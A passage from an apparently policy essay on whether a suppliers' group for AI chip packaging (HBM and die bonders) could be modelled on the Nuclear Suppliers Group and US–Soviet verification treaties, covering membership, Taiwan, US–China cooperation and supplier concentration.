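The NSG considers whether applicants can supply listed goods, have effective export laws, follow its guidelines and belong to the NPT or a similar treaty. An AI suppliers' group could copy the first three criteria, but AI has no equivalent of the NPT to make members' obligations clear. Governments would have to agree on what they were trying to prevent before they could decide what to list.

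Taiwan's participation would be another difficulty. Taiwan is not one of the NSG's 48 participating governments, which matters little for nuclear trade. But a packaging group could hardly work without Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and China would probably refuse to participate alongside Taiwan as an equal government. One way around this is to follow the World Trade Organization, which includes both China and Taiwan, with Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

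The strongest reason to think that rivals could still form a group is that the Soviet Union took part in the London talks. The United States and China may also share some aims. China's draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code, and the ministry's spokesperson called for countries to work together to stop dangerous AI from spreading and to prevent the loss of control over it. The two countries might agree fairly easily to keep HBM production lines away from countries that refuse inspections.

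The NSG's founders were restricting their customers, whereas an AI treaty would also restrict the United States and China themselves. The US–Soviet missile treaties are the closer precedent because both sides accepted the same kinds of limits and inspections. Baker notes that the two sides applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and that every strong nuclear verification system followed a weaker one. The United States and China could begin by telling each other about sales of listed bonders and disclosing their national totals for HBM production. Better control-list parameters would make this exchange easier to run, but both governments would still have to be willing to start it.

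### Few suppliers and short-lived hardware

Packaging has an advantage over nuclear supply because its production is more concentrated. About 110 countries can make items on the Dual-Use List, whereas three companies make nearly all HBM and one Korean firm sells most of the bonders for it. The leading producers of HBM, die bonders and advanced packaging are in South Korea, the United States, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. Adding China makes seven, the number of governments that met in London in 1975. A group this small could share sales records for every listed bonder, which would be impractical for every precise lathe.

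Supply chains also produce many records. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before reaching the final customer. A shipment could go missing at any crossing, but customs officials also have a chance to notice an undeclared one.

The chip industry's rapid change makes control lists hard to maintain, but it also makes stockpiling less useful. Stored enriched uranium remains usable for longer than any treaty is likely to last, whereas accelerators lose much of their value within a few years and bonders need parts, servicing and software. A country that hoarded accelerators and bonders and then left the treaty would have an advantage for a while, but it would need new supplies to keep it.

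Concentration also has a drawback, because a group with so few essential members depends on each of them. If South Korea stayed out, controls on HBM would achieve little. The advantage will shrink as Chinese suppliers improve. AMEC aims to cover at least 70 percent of the types of equipment needed for advanced packaging within five years, according to 박. If it succeeds, Chinese factories could buy most of their packaging tools from a single domestic company by about 2031.
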